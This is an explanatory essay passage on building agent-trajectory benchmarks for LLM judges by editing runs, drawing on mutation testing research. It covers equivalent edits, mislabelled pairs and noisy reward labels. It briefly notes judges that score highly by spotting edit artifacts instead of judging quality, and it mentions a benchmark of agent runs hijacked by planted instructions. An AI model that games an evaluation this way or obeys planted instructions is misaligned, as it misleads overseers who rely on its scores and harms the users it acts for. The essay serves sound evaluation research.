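*Breaking Models to Test the Judge* tests the judges themselves, using 11 hand-designed operators. Each item is a class diagram with a written description of the system it represents. Five operators follow fixed rules to remove a class, an attribute (a property of a class) or a relationship, add an irrelevant relationship, or reverse a relationship's direction. The other six use a language model to add a class or attribute that doesn't belong, because a random addition would be too easy to spot.

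The operators produced 547 mutants from 50 diagrams. The study tested six judges, each pairing one of three language models with one of two prompts. Each judge listed the problems it found in a diagram, and a mutant counted as killed if one of those problems was close enough in meaning to a stored description of the planted defect.

The judges killed 82.4 per cent of the mutants overall, but the rate varied widely between operators. They killed 97.8 per cent of mutants with attributes from an unrelated domain but only 62.3 per cent of those with missing attributes. The rates were lowest for the three operators that remove something. If the same holds for trajectories, deleting a policy check should make a harder negative than adding an absurd tool call.

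People also assessed the judges' complaints about unedited diagrams. GPT-5-mini and GPT-5.3-codex killed almost the same share of mutants, 86.6 and 87.1 per cent, but people accepted only 35.5 per cent of GPT-5-mini's complaints, compared with 63.7 per cent of GPT-5.3-codex's. A judge that complains a lot is more likely to mention the planted defect by chance. Across the six judges, the kill rate and the share of valid complaints correlated at 0.62, and the two measures agreed on the better judge in 11 of 15 comparisons. The study takes this as support for using mutation testing as an inexpensive first comparison. With only six judges, though, a correlation of this size could easily arise by chance.

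Whether an operator makes a diagram worse also depends on the quality of the original. If a diagram already contains an unnecessary class, removing it improves the diagram. In ten of 79 difficult mutants inspected by hand, the edit did little harm. These mutants stayed in the dataset, so a judge lost credit for rightly ignoring those edits.

### One fault or several?

Both sets of operators add one defect at a time, which makes the label easier to defend and shows which kind of fault a judge missed. Real failures often combine several defects. For example, an agent that skips the policy check may then book C because it is the cheapest and tell the user that cancellation is free.

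Software testers can combine two or more edits into a higher-order mutant. This usually achieves little, again because of the coupling effect, but sometimes the edits partly hide each other. *Efficiently Finding Higher-Order Mutants* (Wong, Meinicke and colleagues, 2020) gives an example in which one edit sends a program down the wrong branch and another reverses the values it returns. Two of the three tests detect each edit alone, but only one detects the combination.

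Such cases are rare. Wong and colleagues exhaustively searched one program with 366 single mutants, which form almost 67,000 pairs before counting larger combinations. Only 43 combinations were killed by fewer tests than the number that killed every one of their parts. Across the programs studied, over 90 per cent of the combinations that were at least as hard to kill as their parts contained no more than four edits, mostly close together in the code. Wong and colleagues consider these combinations useful because real faults are often spread out. In two studies they cite, more than 50 and more than 70 per cent of real faults involved more than two locations.

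Harmful edits to a trajectory can cancel out when combined. The Lyon agent's run is wrong if it checks A, books B and reports A, or if it checks and books A but reports B. But if the policy check, the booking and the reply all switch to B, the run is good. A builder therefore can't assume that combining harmful edits makes a trajectory worse, and has to check the label of the combination separately.

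The number of altered lines is also a poor measure of the number of faults. Booking C changes the call, the response and the reply, but it is one fault because the last two changes only keep the record consistent with the first. If the reply also claims that C offers free cancellation, there are two faults, and a judge could detect the false claim but miss the bad booking.

A builder who wants a more natural chain of mistakes can edit one step and let the agent continue from there, but the builder then no longer controls the outcome. For example, the agent may notice that C is non-refundable, cancel at once and book A. Someone then has to decide whether that run is still worse than its parent.

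## When does an edit leave a trajectory no worse?

An edited trajectory can be realistic and still be no worse than the original. Software testers have the same problem with equivalent mutants, and they have measured how common these mutants are and how long they take to identify.

### Why equivalent mutants are hard to recognise

Some equivalent mutants are easy to spot. *Dynamic Mutant Subsumption Analysis using LittleDarwin* (Parsai and Demeyer, 2017) gives the example of a function that multiplies two integers, a and b, by adding up b copies of a. If b is negative, the function first multiplies both numbers by −1. One mutant divides a by −1 instead, which gives the same result.

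Others depend on code far from the change. Schuler and Zeller (2012), in *Covering and Uncovering Equivalent Mutants*, describe a mutant of XStream, a Java library, that could make a formatting check succeed when it should fail. However, the program only reaches this check when a flag is on, and the one line that turns the flag on makes the same check first, so the check would have succeeded anyway.

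No algorithm can determine for every mutant whether it is equivalent to the original program, because such an algorithm would also solve the halting problem. That problem is to decide whether a given program will ever finish, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can do this for all programs. Given any program Q with a fixed input, we can write a second program that runs Q and then returns 1, and a mutant of it that returns 2 instead. If Q finishes, the two return different values. If Q runs forever, neither returns anything, so they are equivalent. An algorithm that could always determine whether a mutant is equivalent would therefore also determine whether Q finishes.

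This proof doesn't apply to a recorded trajectory, but the step that makes an edit harmless may still be far from the edit.

### How common they are

Schuler and Zeller took 20 undetected mutants from each of seven Java programs. For each mutant, they either wrote a test that killed it or concluded from the code that it was equivalent. Of the 140 mutants, 63 (45 per cent) were equivalent. Classifying a mutant took 14 minutes and 28 seconds on average, and 130 minutes at most.

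Equivalent mutants made up only 7.39 per cent of all mutants, including those that the tests had killed. Their share is higher among the survivors because tests remove most of the other mutants but can never remove an equivalent one. This share grows as the tests improve, and with perfect tests only equivalent mutants would survive. Likewise, harmless edits should be more common among the pairs that a good judge gets wrong than in the benchmark as a whole.

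Kushigian, Kaufman and colleagues (2024), in *Equivalent Mutants in the Wild*, checked 1,992 mutants from seven Java projects and found 215 equivalent ones. They skipped mutants that the tests had killed, since those can't be equivalent. After adjusting for this, they estimated that 1.84 to 5.24 per cent of all mutants were equivalent, with a median of 2.97. Of the 1,289 undetected mutants in code that the tests had run, 192 (15 per cent) were equivalent, a third of the rate Schuler and Zeller found. Checking was also faster, at five minutes per mutant, but still took over 160 hours.

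Other figures are higher. *Large Language Models for Multi-Lingual Equivalent Mutant Detection* (2026) cites a range of 4 to 39 per cent of all mutants. *Oracles That Cannot Fail* (2026) reports that comparable studies of cyber-physical systems, in which software controls physical equipment, discard 17 to 22 per cent. Because the figures vary, a benchmark builder can't borrow a single rate from them.

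Much of the variation comes from the operators. In Schuler and Zeller's sample, 56 per cent of the surviving mutants with a changed constant were equivalent, compared with 30 per cent of those with an omitted method call and 17 per cent of the only 12 with a reversed condition. Kushigian and colleagues re-examined an earlier study in which an automatic tool had found 3,904 equivalent mutants, 3,770 of which came from a single operator that adds 1 to a variable or subtracts 1 from it. Such a change has no effect if the program never reads the variable again. If trajectory edits are similar, a few badly designed rules may produce most of the harmless ones.

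Kushigian and colleagues also classified the reasons for equivalence. A mutation is detectable only if the program can reach the mutated code, the mutation changes the program's internal state, and that change affects an output. Only 2 per cent of the equivalent mutants were in unreachable code. Another 67 per cent left the internal state unchanged, and 31 per cent changed it without affecting any output.

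### Worse, equal or better

Even in software, equivalence depends on what a test may observe. Kushigian and colleagues count a mutant as equivalent even if it takes ten times as long to return the same value, because their definition allows tests to inspect only the data available through the program's normal interfaces, not its running time. A team whose tests include a time limit could kill the same mutant.

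For trajectories, the benchmark's criteria settle such questions. Let q(t) be the quality of a trajectory t under those criteria, p the parent and e the edited copy. If the edit is valid, meaning that the record is one that could really occur, there are three possible outcomes:

- q(e) < q(p): the edited run is worse, and the label is right.
- q(e) = q(p): this is an equal-quality edit.
- q(e) > q(p): the edited run is better, which makes this a reversed pair.

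*BabelJudge* always treats the reference trajectory as the correct one, so it cannot record the last two. The table shows how edits to the Lyon run fare under three increasingly strict sets of criteria.

| Edit | Only the booking counts | Required checks and a truthful reply also count | Efficiency also counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent books C, which is non-refundable | Worse | Worse | Worse |
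| The reply gives the total as 290 euros | Equal | Worse | Worse |
| The policy check disappears | Equal | Worse | Worse |
| The agent runs the same search twice | Equal | Equal | Worse |
| The agent checks, books and reports B in place of A | Equal | Equal | Equal |
| The parent contains two identical searches, and one disappears | Equal | Equal | Better |

The first set of criteria resembles how some benchmarks score agents, though it may look too lenient. Mohammadi notes that τ-bench, a benchmark for tool-using agents, checks the final state of a database. By that standard, most of these edits leave the trajectory no worse.

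The switch to B is harmless under all three sets because none of them rewards a lower price. If the user had asked for the cheapest refundable room, the switch would make the run worse. With that request, if the parent had booked B, a rule that replaced B with A would improve the run. The same substitution rule can therefore be harmless, make a run worse or improve it.

Coarse scales also create ties. On Wang and colleagues' planning scale, one redundant call lowers a perfect run's score from 5 to 4, but a second leaves it at 4. In the tool-irrelevance family, a single unnecessary call lowers the score to 3.

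*Gaming the Judge* (2026) rewrites the reasoning in agents' runs and leaves every action and observation unchanged. This can't turn a failed run into a successful one, so the study counts it as an error if a judge rejects the original and then accepts the rewritten version. The two runs are equal if a benchmark grades only task success, but a benchmark that also grades the reasoning could justifiably rank one above the other.

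Checking that an edit changed something is therefore not enough. *Time to REFLECT* (2026) edits the runs of research agents, uses automatic filters to remove pairs with no substantive change, and then has people validate the data. The switch from A to B would pass such a filter.

### How much the criterion matters

*Mutation Testing for Multi-Agent Workflows* (Kahani and Bagherzadeh, 2026) compared three criteria on the same set of mutants, which were altered agent systems rather than altered recordings of trajectories. Each system has several agents and a specification that lists their instructions, the tools each may or may not use, and the agents to which each can hand a conversation. In one customer-service system, a triage agent passes each request either to an agent that answers common questions or to one that books seats. The question-answering agent may look up answers but may not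 change a seat.

Each of the 14 operators makes one change to the specification:

- **Hand-offs:** remove, redirect, reverse or add one.
- **Tools:** take a tool away from an agent, replace it with another, rename it, or make it return errors or malformed data.
- **Prohibitions:** remove one, turn one into a permission, or forbid a tool that the agent needs.
- **Agents:** remove an agent, delete its instructions, or swap the instructions of two agents.

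The operators produced 1,873 mutants of ten systems. Kahani and Bagherzadeh limited the number per operator and ran 1,084 of them, using GPT-4.1 mini for the agents. They tested each mutant on prompts related to the changed part and ran every prompt three times. A mutant counted as different on a prompt if at least two of its three runs differed from the original system's usual behaviour. To count as different on forbidden calls, the mutant had to make a call that the original specification prohibits. The experiment took 29,601 agent runs.

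| Comparison | What counts | Detectable mutants |
|---|---|---|
| Coordination | A change in the tools used, the blocked attempts or the hand-offs, in any order | 983 (91%) |
| Outcome | A change in whether the agent completes the task, or in the sequence of steps | 1,010 (93%) |
| Forbidden calls | A successful call that the original specification prohibits | 177 (16%) |

Two operators produced all 177 mutants that made forbidden calls. One turns a prohibition into a permission (116 of its 126 mutants made such calls), and the other gives an agent a different tool (61 of 157). If only forbidden calls mattered, at least 833 of the 1,010 mutants that changed the outcome or the steps would therefore count as harmless.

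Overall, similar numbers of mutants changed the coordination and the outcome, but of the 80 mutants with a faulty tool, 45 changed the coordination and 62 changed the outcome. If a lookup tool starts returning errors, the agent may still call it, so the set of tools used stays the same, but the agent can no longer answer the question.

The first two criteria measure whether a mutant differs from the original, not whether it is worse. When an operator removes a prohibition without granting permission, the tool stays unavailable to the agent. None of these 126 mutants made a forbidden call, but 91 changed the coordination, probably because the system no longer recorded blocked attempts. Similarly, 112 of the 120 mutants with an extra hand-off were detectable, although a new hand-off could sometimes take the user to the right agent sooner.

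In the customer-service system, the operator that swaps two agents' instructions had no effect because the two specialists have identical instructions. A simple text comparison catches this. Comparing only the lists of agents, tools and links can wrongly treat a mutant as equivalent, because breaking a tool or deleting an agent's instructions leaves those lists unchanged. When Kahani and Bagherzadeh ran the 47 mutants with deleted instructions, coordination changed in 36 of them.

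They also measured how many detectable mutants smaller sets of tests would catch. The full set catches all of them because it determines which mutants count as detectable. The best of three smaller sets caught 71.7 per cent of those that changed the coordination and 55.9 per cent of those that made forbidden calls. Mutants that removed prohibitions were the hardest to catch. Under the outcome criterion, the smaller sets caught between 19 and 28 per cent of them. Since all of these mutants were detectable, a low detection rate is poor evidence that a mutant is equivalent.

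The remaining mutants aren't necessarily equivalent either. They might behave differently on prompts that Kahani and Bagherzadeh didn't try. Identifying the equivalent ones would take a manual audit, and the paper reports no results from one. Chance variation in the model's behaviour could also make some equivalent mutants look different, despite the repeated runs.

The percentages don't carry over to edited trajectories, which are fixed records and have to be worse than their parents, not just different.

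### When common edits misfire

The table lists conditions under which common edits do not make a run worse. These conditions follow from what each edit does, not from errors found in a particular benchmark.

| Edit | Misfires when | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Drop or change a constraint | The plan meets the original constraint anyway | Equal |
| Replace an entity | The replacement meets every requirement | Equal, or better if it suits the user more |
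| Change a number | Nothing that the benchmark grades depends on it | Equal |
| Repeat a failed call | The error was temporary | Equal or better |
| Repeat a successful call | The information may have changed, or the user asked for a refresh | Equal or better |
| Add a call | The agent needed the information | Better |
| Reorder steps | The steps don't depend on each other | Equal |
| Delete a call | The agent didn't need the response | Better if efficiency counts, otherwise equal |
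| Give up early | No further attempt could have worked | Equal or better |

**Constraints.** Suppose a rule deletes the free-cancellation condition from the Lyon agent's written plan. During a live run, the agent might then choose a different hotel. In a recorded trajectory, the later steps stay the same unless the rule changes them too, so the agent still reads A's policy and books A. The mistake affects only the plan, much like a mutation that changes a program's state but none of its outputs.

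The rule makes a trajectory worse only if it also changes the choice and the new choice breaks the constraint. An agent that forgets about cancellation and looks for the lowest price will book C, which is a clear fault. An agent that forgets the limit of 120 euros but still wants the cheapest refundable room will book A, as before. An agent that lowers the limit to 100 euros can still book A, and one that raises it to 150 goes wrong only if it then picks a hotel that costs more than 120.

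**Entity substitutions** involve a trade-off that Kushigian and colleagues describe for programs. Changing the condition a < b to a >= b reverses it, so every test that reaches the condition will make the program behave differently. Changing it to a != b matters only when a is greater than b. The second mutant is harder to kill and therefore more useful, but also more likely to be equivalent to the original program. For example, in a loop that counts up from 0 and stops at 10, the counter never exceeds 10, so the change has no effect.

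For a user who wants to stay in Lyon, a hotel in Marseille is an obvious mistake. Another Lyon hotel at a similar price is much harder to recognise as wrong, but also much more likely to be a good choice. A rule that, like C, requires the replacement to break a specific condition can keep the subtle substitutions and avoid most of the harmless ones.

Repeating a failed call is pointless if the call has a misspelt argument, but it is often the right response to a timeout. For error recovery, Wang and colleagues define a blind retry as repeating essentially the same failing call without a meaningful change, with no exception for temporary errors. Under their planning criteria, however, a repeat after an error is not redundant. The same retry could therefore be a fault under the error-recovery criteria and acceptable under the planning criteria.

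Repeating a successful call can be legitimate too. The planning criteria exempt repeats that the user explicitly asked for, such as refreshing the prices. They also define a call as redundant only if an earlier response already supplied the information. An agent that checks a bank balance, makes a transfer and checks the balance again has made the same call twice, but the first response could not have shown the new balance.

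**Added calls.** An extra call doesn't help if it tells the agent nothing useful, but a rule may insert one into a run where the agent should have used a tool and didn't. Wang and colleagues allow for this in their criteria for tool irrelevance, with a category for mislabelled tasks in which an available tool would help. If the rule adds a call to that tool, the edited run may be better than its parent.

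**Order.** The Lyon agent could read the policies of A and B in either order, but if it booked A before reading A's policy, it would commit the user to a hotel it hadn't checked. Order matters when a step uses an earlier response, when one step changes what another finds, or when a written procedure requires a particular sequence. Kushigian and colleagues point out a similar weakness in a mutation tool that moves program statements, since it can swap two independent variable declarations, which has no effect.

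**Deletions.** PIT, a mutation tool for Java, deletes method calls. According to Kushigian and colleagues, a deletion can produce an equivalent mutant when the call closes a file that the program would have closed anyway. In a trajectory, deleting a needless call can create a reversed pair if the criteria reward efficiency. A rule should delete a call only if its response was needed for a later action, a statement in the reply or a required check.

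An agent that stops after one error fails the user if correcting an argument would have solved the problem. But if the booking system is down for the day, stopping at once and saying so is better than trying five more times. Wang and colleagues therefore define premature surrender as giving up when obvious fixes exist, and allow full marks for an honest alternative.

Whether an edit to a refusal makes the trajectory worse also depends on the request. A refusal in the last turn is late only if the agent has already made progress towards something harmful, so it is on time if the user's first harmful request comes in that turn. Replacing a refusal with a helpful answer normally makes a safety run worse, but it corrects a mistake if the parent refused a question about laws, regulations or safe procedures, which the criteria treat as harmless.

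## What do mislabelled pairs do to benchmark scores?

If an edit fails to make a response worse as intended and nobody removes the pair, the benchmark grades judges against a wrong label. This lowers the scores of good judges and can raise the score of a bad one.

### Measured and true accuracy

Let e be the share of equal-quality pairs in a benchmark and r the share of reversed pairs. Let a be a judge's true accuracy, meaning how often it picks the better run when one of them is better. The judge gets a share a of the sound pairs right. An equal-quality pair has no fault to find, so a judge with no other preference picks the parent half the time. On a reversed pair, the judge agrees with the label only by making a mistake, which happens with probability 1 − a. Together these give

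measured accuracy = (1 − e − r)a + e/2 + r(1 − a)

For a = 0.9, e = 0.1 and r = 0.02, this is 0.792 + 0.05 + 0.002 = 0.844. The judge is 90 per cent accurate but scores 84.4. Rearranging the formula shows the effect on comparisons:

measured accuracy − ½ = (1 − e − 2r)(a − ½)

Guessing still scores 50 per cent, but every judge's lead over guessing shrinks to 1 − e − 2r times its true size, as do the gaps between judges. Here the factor is 0.86, so a true gap of 5 points appears as 4.3. The equal-quality pairs also add noise. If two judges near 90 per cent make their mistakes independently, the smaller gap and added noise mean that telling them apart takes about 60 per cent more pairs than on a clean benchmark.

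A perfect judge scores only 93 per cent on this benchmark, so a higher score is a warning sign. In an extreme example from *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026), one of 47 contract-review cases requires the agent to report a full stop in a standard preamble as a fatal compliance violation. No honest reading of the contract produces that answer, so a perfect score on the set means something has gone wrong.

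### A hypothetical for Plan-RewardBench

Wang and colleagues don't report how many rule-based edits in Plan-RewardBench, if any, failed to make a trajectory worse. These edits make up 8 per cent of its trajectories. Suppose they also accounted for 8 per cent of its pairs, and that a fifth of those pairs were equal in quality. Then 1.6 per cent of all pairs would be equal in quality (e = 0.016), and a perfect judge would lose 0.8 points, slightly more than the 0.75 points between the top evaluator and the fourth.

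This estimate is rough because a share of trajectories is not the same as a share of pairs. Rule-based edits might make up 16 per cent of the negatives, which would double the loss. The headline score also gives each group of pairs equal weight whatever its size, so one equal-quality pair would lower a perfect judge's score by 0.14 points in safety refusal but only 0.02 in error recovery. The scoring panel may already have removed many of the harmless edits.

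No evaluator is close to perfect. With e at 0.016, any judge with a true accuracy of 70 per cent would lose about 0.3 points. The ranking is more likely to change if judges have different biases on the equal-quality pairs. A judge that always picked the parent on these pairs would score 1.6 points above an equally accurate one that never did, which is more than the 0.89 points separating the top five evaluators.

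Large gaps between judges' benchmark scores are safer to rely on than small ones. In a separate test, Wang and colleagues had an agent make four attempts at each task in a tool-calling benchmark and let a judge choose one. The agent scored 55.1 when Qwen-Plus chose, 49.4 when the judge with the lowest Plan-RewardBench score chose, and 49.3 when the choice was random. The three judges in between ranked in the same order as on Plan-RewardBench, except for two whose scores there were only 0.01 points apart.

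### Judges that recognise the edit

The formula assumes that a judge cannot tell which run is the parent, but edits can leave traces. A judge that recognises edited text could ignore quality, always pick the other run and score 100 per cent, including on the equal-quality and reversed pairs. In the example above, it would beat a perfect judge by 7 points.

A judge also gains from spotting the edit in only some of the pairs. Suppose it spots the edit in half of them and is only 70 per cent accurate on the rest, where it has to compare the runs. It would score 83.6, almost as much as the judge with a true accuracy of 90 per cent. It would lose this advantage on pairs of natural runs.

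Xu and Gao (2026) show in *Auditing Failure Attribution* how strong such traces can be. They examined benchmarks that ask a judge which step caused a run to fail. In one, Who&When Pro, the builders cause an error by adding an instruction to the agent's prompt at one step, then let the run continue. Xu and Gao trained a simple classifier on the words in each step. It reads one step at a time, so it can't check that step against the task or the rest of the run. In 311 runs by an agent that plays text games, the classifier found the faulty step every time, whereas GPT-4.1, which read the whole record, found it in 58.8 per cent of runs. In 3,276 runs by another agent, the classifier found 95.2 per cent of the errors from the agent's reasoning alone. Its strongest cues included common words such as "already" and "so".

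The classifier's advantage did not extend to natural failures. On AFTraj, a benchmark with both injected and natural errors, a similar classifier beat GPT-4.1 on injected errors by 65.7 to 48.1 per cent but lost on natural ones by 20.0 to 54.5. Each got 82 of the 163 failures right, so their overall scores were identical. Part of the contrast may come from the tasks, since all the coding failures were injected and most of the natural ones came from tool-using agents. The classifier scored 45.7 points lower on natural errors than on injected ones across all failures, but only 12.5 points lower among the 68 failures by tool-using agents, and that smaller drop could be due to chance.

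Training can teach a judge to rely on an accidental clue to where the error is. In the text-game runs, the recorded reasoning almost always stops at the faulty step because of how the builders resumed the run. Xu and Gao fine-tuned two small models on these runs, and both then located at least 99.7 per cent of the errors. When Xu and Gao added plausible reasoning to the later steps and left the error unchanged, the larger model lost 31 to 36 points and the smaller one lost 98 to 99. GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 5, which had no such training, lost at most 9 points.

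A language model wrote the injected errors in these runs, so they may share its habits of phrasing. Errors made by a fixed rule avoid this problem, but they are repetitive. For example, if a rule always inserts a redundant call directly after the original, a judge can learn to reject that pattern even when the second call was justified.

### Why the hardest pairs are the most suspect

Builders who want a difficult benchmark often keep the pairs that existing judges get wrong. This removes a much larger share of the sound pairs than of the mislabelled ones. Suppose 50 of 1,000 pairs are equal in quality and the other 950 are sound. Four judges rate every pair independently, and the builder keeps the pairs that at most one judge gets right. Each judge has an even chance of getting an equal-quality pair right, so such a pair survives with probability 5/16. A sound pair's chance of surviving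 depends on how accurate the judges are.

| | At the start | Kept, judges 70% accurate | Kept, judges 90% accurate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound pairs | 950 | 79.5 | 3.5 |
| Equal-quality pairs | 50 | 15.6 | 15.6 |
| Share mislabelled | 5% | 16% | 82% |

Like equivalent mutants, mislabelled pairs make up a larger share of the survivors as the detectors improve. Reversed pairs are even more likely to survive, because good judges consistently disagree with their labels. If the judges were 90 per cent accurate, about 95 per cent of reversed pairs would survive.

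Real judges are not independent. Some sound pairs are hard for all of them, and those pairs survive too. If all four judges failed on the same 2 per cent of sound pairs and were 90 per cent accurate on the rest, the mislabelled share would be about 41 per cent instead of 82. But judges may also share a preference on equal-quality pairs, such as favouring longer replies, and more of those pairs would then survive.

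Guo (2026), in *Hard or Mislabeled?*, measured the effect on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. According to the newer human relabelling of its 50,000 validation images, 11.1 per cent of the original labels are wrong. The share rises to 28 per cent among images that one widely used classifier gets wrong, and to 61 per cent among those that all 66 classifiers in the main comparison get wrong. Only 11 per cent of this last group were clearly the hard images a benchmark builder would want, with a correct label and a single labelled object that no classifier recognised.

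Human selection can keep label errors from building up when a benchmark is made of examples that a model got wrong. ImageNet-A was built from photographs that a classifier had misclassified, from which people then chose the clear ones. In Guo's audit, about 10 per cent of ImageNet-A's labels were wrong, no more than in ImageNet itself.

Reward benchmarks show the same pattern. In *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, Land and Bikel (2026) collected the answers of 114 models to 20,986 items from seven benchmarks, including RM-Bench and both versions of RewardBench. Every general language model disagreed with the label on the same 27 items. Land and Bikel inspected these items and found that 22 were mislabelled and the other five had no clear best answer.

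### Audits of reward and agent benchmarks

Land and Bikel also flagged 874 items that stronger models get wrong more often than weaker ones. GPT-5.4 read other models' arguments for and against each label, then classed 81 per cent of the flagged items as mislabelled or a matter of taste, compared with 3 per cent of the rest. These rates suggest that 6 or 7 per cent of the items they analysed have a wrong or disputable label. GPT-5.4 may make the same mistakes as the other models, although Land and Bikel checked the most suspicious items by hand.

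Land and Bikel flagged 15 per cent of RM-Bench's easy chat pairs, 13 per cent of the normal ones and 32 per cent of the hard ones. RM-Bench's builders made the rejected responses in these pairs by inserting factual errors into good responses. Land and Bikel flagged only 1 to 3 per cent of the mathematics pairs, where the label depends on whether the final answer is correct.

Some insertions left the response correct. In one pair, both responses describe the sorting algorithm Timsort in a single sentence. One calls its last stage "merge sort-like" and the other calls it "divide-and-conquer", but merge sort is a divide-and-conquer method. Other pairs have their labels reversed. The hard pairs match a very short correct response with a detailed faulty one, and the shortening sometimes removed the answer. For example, when a user asks for a program that finds the common elements of two arrays,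 the chosen response only restates the request, while the rejected one contains working code. Some of the low accuracy that Liu and colleagues found on the hard pairs may therefore come from wrong labels rather than a bias toward attractive style.

The reward model Skywork-Reward V2 Llama 8B agreed with 78 per cent of the flagged labels, compared with 38 per cent for other reward models, so wrong labels raise its score relative to theirs. Land and Bikel suggest that its training data may have overlapped with the benchmarks, or that its developers tuned it too closely to them, but it isn't possible to tell which from the answers alone.

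*A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling* (2025) provides evidence in RewardBench's favour. Three doctoral students each annotated 50 of the tasks that the study's ten best models most often got wrong. The paper reports 98 per cent agreement and treats this as confirmation of the labels' quality. This need not contradict the later audit. Half of RewardBench consists of reasoning tasks, where Land and Bikel flagged fewer than 1 per cent of items. Weaker models also fail on more correctly labelled pairs, so mislabelled pairs make up a smaller share of their failures.

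Preferences collected from people contain errors too. *First-Order In-Context Shapley* (Song, Watson and colleagues, 2026) audited the test set of HH-RLHF, a collection of human preferences between chat responses. The audit selected 450 suspicious pairs out of 8,552 and had Gemini 3.1 Pro compare each with a similar pair. Gemini judged 191 labels to be wrong. Three other language models disagreed with these labels 73 to 83 per cent of the time, against about 37 per cent for the whole test set. However, when two further models repeated Gemini's check, all three agreed on only 38 of the errors, so the estimated error rate depends heavily on which model does the checking.

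Two audits of agent runs found few errors in the main labels. Reviewers for *ATBench* (2026) read all 1,000 of its runs and changed only five verdicts on whether a run was safe. They also made 165 corrections to finer labels, such as the type of failure, in 129 runs. Choosing between a good run and a slightly edited copy is probably more like assigning these finer labels than judging safety.

*AgentDrift* (2026) contains runs in which planted instructions hijack an agent. Its auditors read 1,200 runs and found 99.6 per cent correctly labelled. An earlier draft of the labelling protocol described the labels loosely, and fewer than one in ten of the "attacked" labels assigned under it were right. The builders discovered this by reading the runs and rewrote the protocol before accepting any data.

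### Training on wrong labels

Developers also train reward models on pairs like these, and random label errors reduce the models' accuracy surprisingly little. If the first response in a pair would win with probability p under correct labels, and a share s of the labels is swapped at random, it wins with probability s + (1 − 2s)p in the training data. When s is below one half, this is above one half whenever p is, so the ranking stays the same. But the gap between the two scores shrinks. With 10 per cent of labels swapped, a probability of 0.9 becomes 0.82, and the score gap under the Bradley–Terry model falls from 2.2 to 1.5.

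*Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) trained reward models on HH-RLHF with some of the preference labels swapped. Swapping 10 per cent of the labels lowered accuracy by only 0.9 points. For a model with 86 million parameters, swapping 16 per cent halved the average gap between the scores of preferred and rejected responses; for one with 2 billion, it took 33 per cent. At 50 per cent the labels carry no information, and using the resulting model to pick the best of up to 64 responses was no better than picking at random. Yet the model's scores for the responses it picked kept rising as the number of candidates grew, so a developer who watched only those scores would have seen what looked like steady improvement.

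The effect also depends on which labels are wrong. When Wu swapped 30 per cent of the labels, choosing the pairs with the largest score gaps left most of the signal intact, while choosing those with the smallest gaps nearly destroyed it. This is a problem for hard negatives, because mislabelled pairs tend to have small gaps.

Equal-quality pairs do harm even when their labels are random. *Learning Guarantee of Reward Modeling Using Deep Neural Networks* (2025) simulated training sets in which 10 to 80 per cent of the pairs were close to ties, with a preference probability between 0.4 and 0.6. Relying on the trained model lost more reward as the share of these pairs grew.

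Editing rules produce systematic errors. A rule that swaps one suitable hotel for another always labels the original choice as better. If the original agents usually book the first suitable hotel in the search results, a reward model trained on these pairs may learn to prefer the first hotel listed. More pairs from the same rule would strengthen that preference.

Xie, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning*, studied another systematic error, in reward models that score single steps of mathematical solutions. Steps are often labelled automatically by having a language model continue from each one several times. A step is labelled correct if any continuation reaches the right answer, so a wrong step is approved whenever a continuation corrects the mistake and reaches that answer. A reward model trained on such labels scored 30.4 on a test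 of finding errors, on a measure combining accuracy on faulty and on correct solutions. The score rose to 44.3 when Xie and colleagues discounted continuations that had corrected the step, and to 57.4 when the reward model also revised labels that strongly contradicted its predictions. They also had each version pick the best of eight solutions to problems from four mathematics benchmarks. The version trained on the original labels averaged 71.5 per cent, slightly below the 72.7 per cent for generating a single solution without a reward model, while the final version averaged 75.9 per cent.

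Repairing human preference data brought smaller gains. Song and colleagues trained a language model on about 160,000 HH-RLHF pairs, then trained it again from scratch after reversing or deleting the labels that Gemini had rejected. Accuracy on the original test set rose from 68.45 to 68.96 per cent.

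## Did the judge detect the fault, or would it have flagged the run anyway?

A benchmark's results can mislead even if every label is right. A judge may flag a faulty run for a reason unrelated to the fault, or miss a fault that its input doesn't reveal. Similarly, when a test fails to kill a mutant, software testers have to ask how far the effects of the fault spread.

### When a fault becomes visible

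According to Kushigian and colleagues, detecting a mutation requires that a test reach the mutated code and that the mutation change the program's state and affect an output. In *Model-driven Test Design*, Johnson-Matthews (2024) adds a fourth condition, revealability, which requires the tester to observe at least part of what is wrong.

*Formal Analysis of Reachability, Infection and Propagation Conditions in Mutation Testing* (Mirian-Hosseinabadi, 2024) gives the example of a function that tests whether a whole number is even. If the number is negative, the function first reverses its sign. A mutant sets it to 0 instead.

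| Input | Number held by the original | Number held by the mutant | Original's answer | Mutant's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 4 | Even | Even |
| −6 | 6 | 0 | Even | Even |
| −7 | 7 | 0 | Odd | Even |

The input 4 never reaches the mutated line. With −6, the mutant holds the wrong number, but 0 and 6 are both even, so its answer is still right. Only −7 produces a wrong answer.

Testers would say that −6 kills this mutant weakly and −7 kills it strongly. Mohammadi credits this distinction to William Howden's 1982 work. In weak mutation testing, a test kills a mutant if the program's state differs just after the mutated code runs. In strong mutation testing, the final output has to differ. Weak mutation testing takes less computation because testers don't have to run every mutant to the end. Testers can also work out which data they need. For example, if a program compares two numbers,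 three cases (the first number is smaller, equal or larger) are enough to tell any comparison operator from any other. But a weakly killed mutant may still give the right answer.

A wrong value can also reach a test that doesn't check it. *Leveraging Propagated Infection to Crossfire Mutants* (2024) found that this happened with 19 to 84 per cent of surviving mutants, depending on the project. In one project, adding checks to the existing tests could kill 243 of the 288 survivors.

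### Faults outside the judge's view

Whether a judge can detect a fault also depends on its view, the part of the trajectory it receives. If an edit deletes the policy check from the Lyon run, a judge that sees only the user's request and the agent's final reply reads the same text as before. A judge with the full record could notice that the call is missing.

Whether an edit makes a run worse and whether it appears in the view are separate questions. Here are four edits to the Lyon run, under criteria that require the necessary checks and a truthful reply:

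| Edit | Worse than the parent? | Changes the reply? |
|---|---|---|
| The policy check disappears | Yes | No |
| The reply gives the total as 210 euros instead of 190 | Yes | Yes |
| The agent checks, books and reports B in place of A | No | Yes |
| The search request lists its fields in a different order | No | No |

A judge that reads only the reply can't detect the missing policy check, because the reply is the same with or without it. To that judge, the run resembles an equivalent mutant, but it is still worse than the original, and a judge with more information could detect the fault. The switch to hotel B is not a fault, however much information the judge has. A benchmark builder should therefore discard the pair with hotel B, keep the pair with the missing check, and record which views of the run reveal the fault.

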